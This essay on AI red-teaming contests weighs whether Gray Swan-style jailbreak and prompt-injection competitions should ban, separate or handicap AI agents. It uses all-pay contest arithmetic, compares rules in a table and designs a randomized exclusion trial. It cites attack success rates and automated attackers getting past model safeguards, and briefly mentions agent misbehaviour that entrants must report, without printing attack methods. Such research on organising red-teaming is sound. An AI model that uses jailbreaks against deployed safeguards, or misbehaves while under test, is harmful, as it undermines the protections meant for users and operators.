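An AI agent could be the strongest competitor in a red-teaming contest. In December 2025, Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported a study with Stanford in which purpose-built agents outperformed most human professionals at finding ways into real computer networks, at a fraction of the cost. Getting past a model's safeguards is a different task, but AI companies already use automated attackers for it too. An entrant who runs a similar tool may mostly repeat what the company has already found.

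AI can also produce large numbers of weak reports, as the curl project found. In 2025 Gray Swan banned automated tools and required people to write their attacks by hand, citing fairness and authenticity in its general rules. Kahn reports that in the 2026 relaunch, a person must direct each AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour. That rule seems to concern safety more than competition, and it doesn't settle whether entrants may use AI to write their attacks.

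An organiser might get more effort from people by separating them from AI agents. Suppose the highest effort always wins, and the two best people value the prize at 20 and 19 units of work. The prize is worth 500 units to an AI agent, because each unit takes it far fewer resources. If everyone knows these values, the all-pay formulas put the two people's combined effort at 0.4 units with the agent in the contest and 18.5 without it.

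If the organiser gives half the money to a league for people and half to one for AI agents, the people would make an effort of about 9.3. The AI league would need at least two strong entrants, since a single strong entrant could win without trying. But total effort is no longer a good measure, because AI work costs so little. The organiser should count the distinct valid finds in both leagues and compare that number with the time spent checking reports.

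| Rule for AI agents | Likely benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | People no longer face a rival that works almost for free | The sponsor loses the agents' finds, and entrants can secretly use AI |
| Separate league | People compete with each other and the sponsor keeps the agents' finds | The prize money has to cover two contests, and people can enter the wrong one |
| Handicap | Everyone stays in one contest | It needs a good measure of ability, and entrants have a reason to hide their use of AI |
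| Submission limit | Triage takes less time | A strong agent can still discourage people, and a very productive one may hold back real finds |

A separate league for AI seems the best of these options for a competition with a leaderboard, if the organiser can tell who is using AI. When people work closely with AI tools, it may be impossible to separate their work from the AI's. The organiser could then run one league that allows any tool and a smaller, supervised league without AI.

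In the example, the organiser would have to count the better person's effort 25 times as much to put them on equal terms with the agent. In a first-to-find contest, a simpler handicap is to let people start several days before AI agents. The sponsor waits longer but doesn't need a score.

A submission limit is more useful for a bounty where experts check every report. Entrants should still be able to test ideas freely before submitting them. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, entrants made about 272,000 attempts but submitted only 68,000 for judging, and 13% of those succeeded. Automatic judges could handle that many, so a limit would have saved little. An organiser with human judges could use a trial limit like GitHub's.

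### A trial of exclusion

These competitions take place often enough for an organiser to test exclusion directly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026. The organiser could use earlier rounds to identify the few teams that usually dominate.

It would then pair new tasks of similar difficulty and randomly close one task in each pair to the dominant teams. Everyone would know before starting whether those teams could enter. Both tasks in a pair would have the same prize, model and time limit.

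The instructions would have to match too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that incentives ranged from prize money to appeals to help make AI safer. An AI system then generated attacks under 45 versions of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The study didn't vary incentives or test people, and the instructions with examples also differed in other ways. Still, the gap is large enough that differences in instructions could hide the effect of a ban or be mistaken for it.

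The organiser should randomly assign each ordinary entrant to one of the two tasks in a pair. If entrants could choose and all moved to the task without the dominant teams, effort there would rise even if nobody worked harder overall. Dominant teams should have the same amount of time for each task open to them, so that they don't shift effort there from the tasks closed to them.

The trial should measure:

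- hours of work by everyone, with AI running time recorded separately
- distinct valid finds, judged by experts who don't know which tasks were closed
- hours spent on triage

Hours measure effort better than attempts do, because software can make thousands of attempts in a few minutes. The organiser should include the dominant teams' work in the total. If those teams do 30% of the work on the open tasks, the others would have to work 43% more on tasks that exclude them to keep the total the same.

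Half the pairs could use a first-to-find prize, and the other half could use a leaderboard with most of the money going to first place. According to the theory, a ban should lower total effort with a first-to-find prize and is more likely to raise it with a leaderboard. Including some easy first-to-find tasks would help, because a strong team should discourage others more when somebody is likely to succeed.

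The number of tasks matters more than the number of attempts. If total effort within a matched pair typically differs by 30% for unrelated reasons, the organiser would need about 32 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% effect. With 20 pairs, roughly as many as the 2025 challenge could have supplied, the organiser could reliably detect only effects of about 19% or more. Comparing the two prize rules would take more pairs, which the organiser could collect over several rounds.

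The trial should use simulated tasks with little potential for harm rather than biological questions. After each round, the organiser could let the dominant teams try the tasks that were closed to them, for a separate reward. The sponsor would then still learn about the flaws they found, and could see which ones a permanent ban would have missed.
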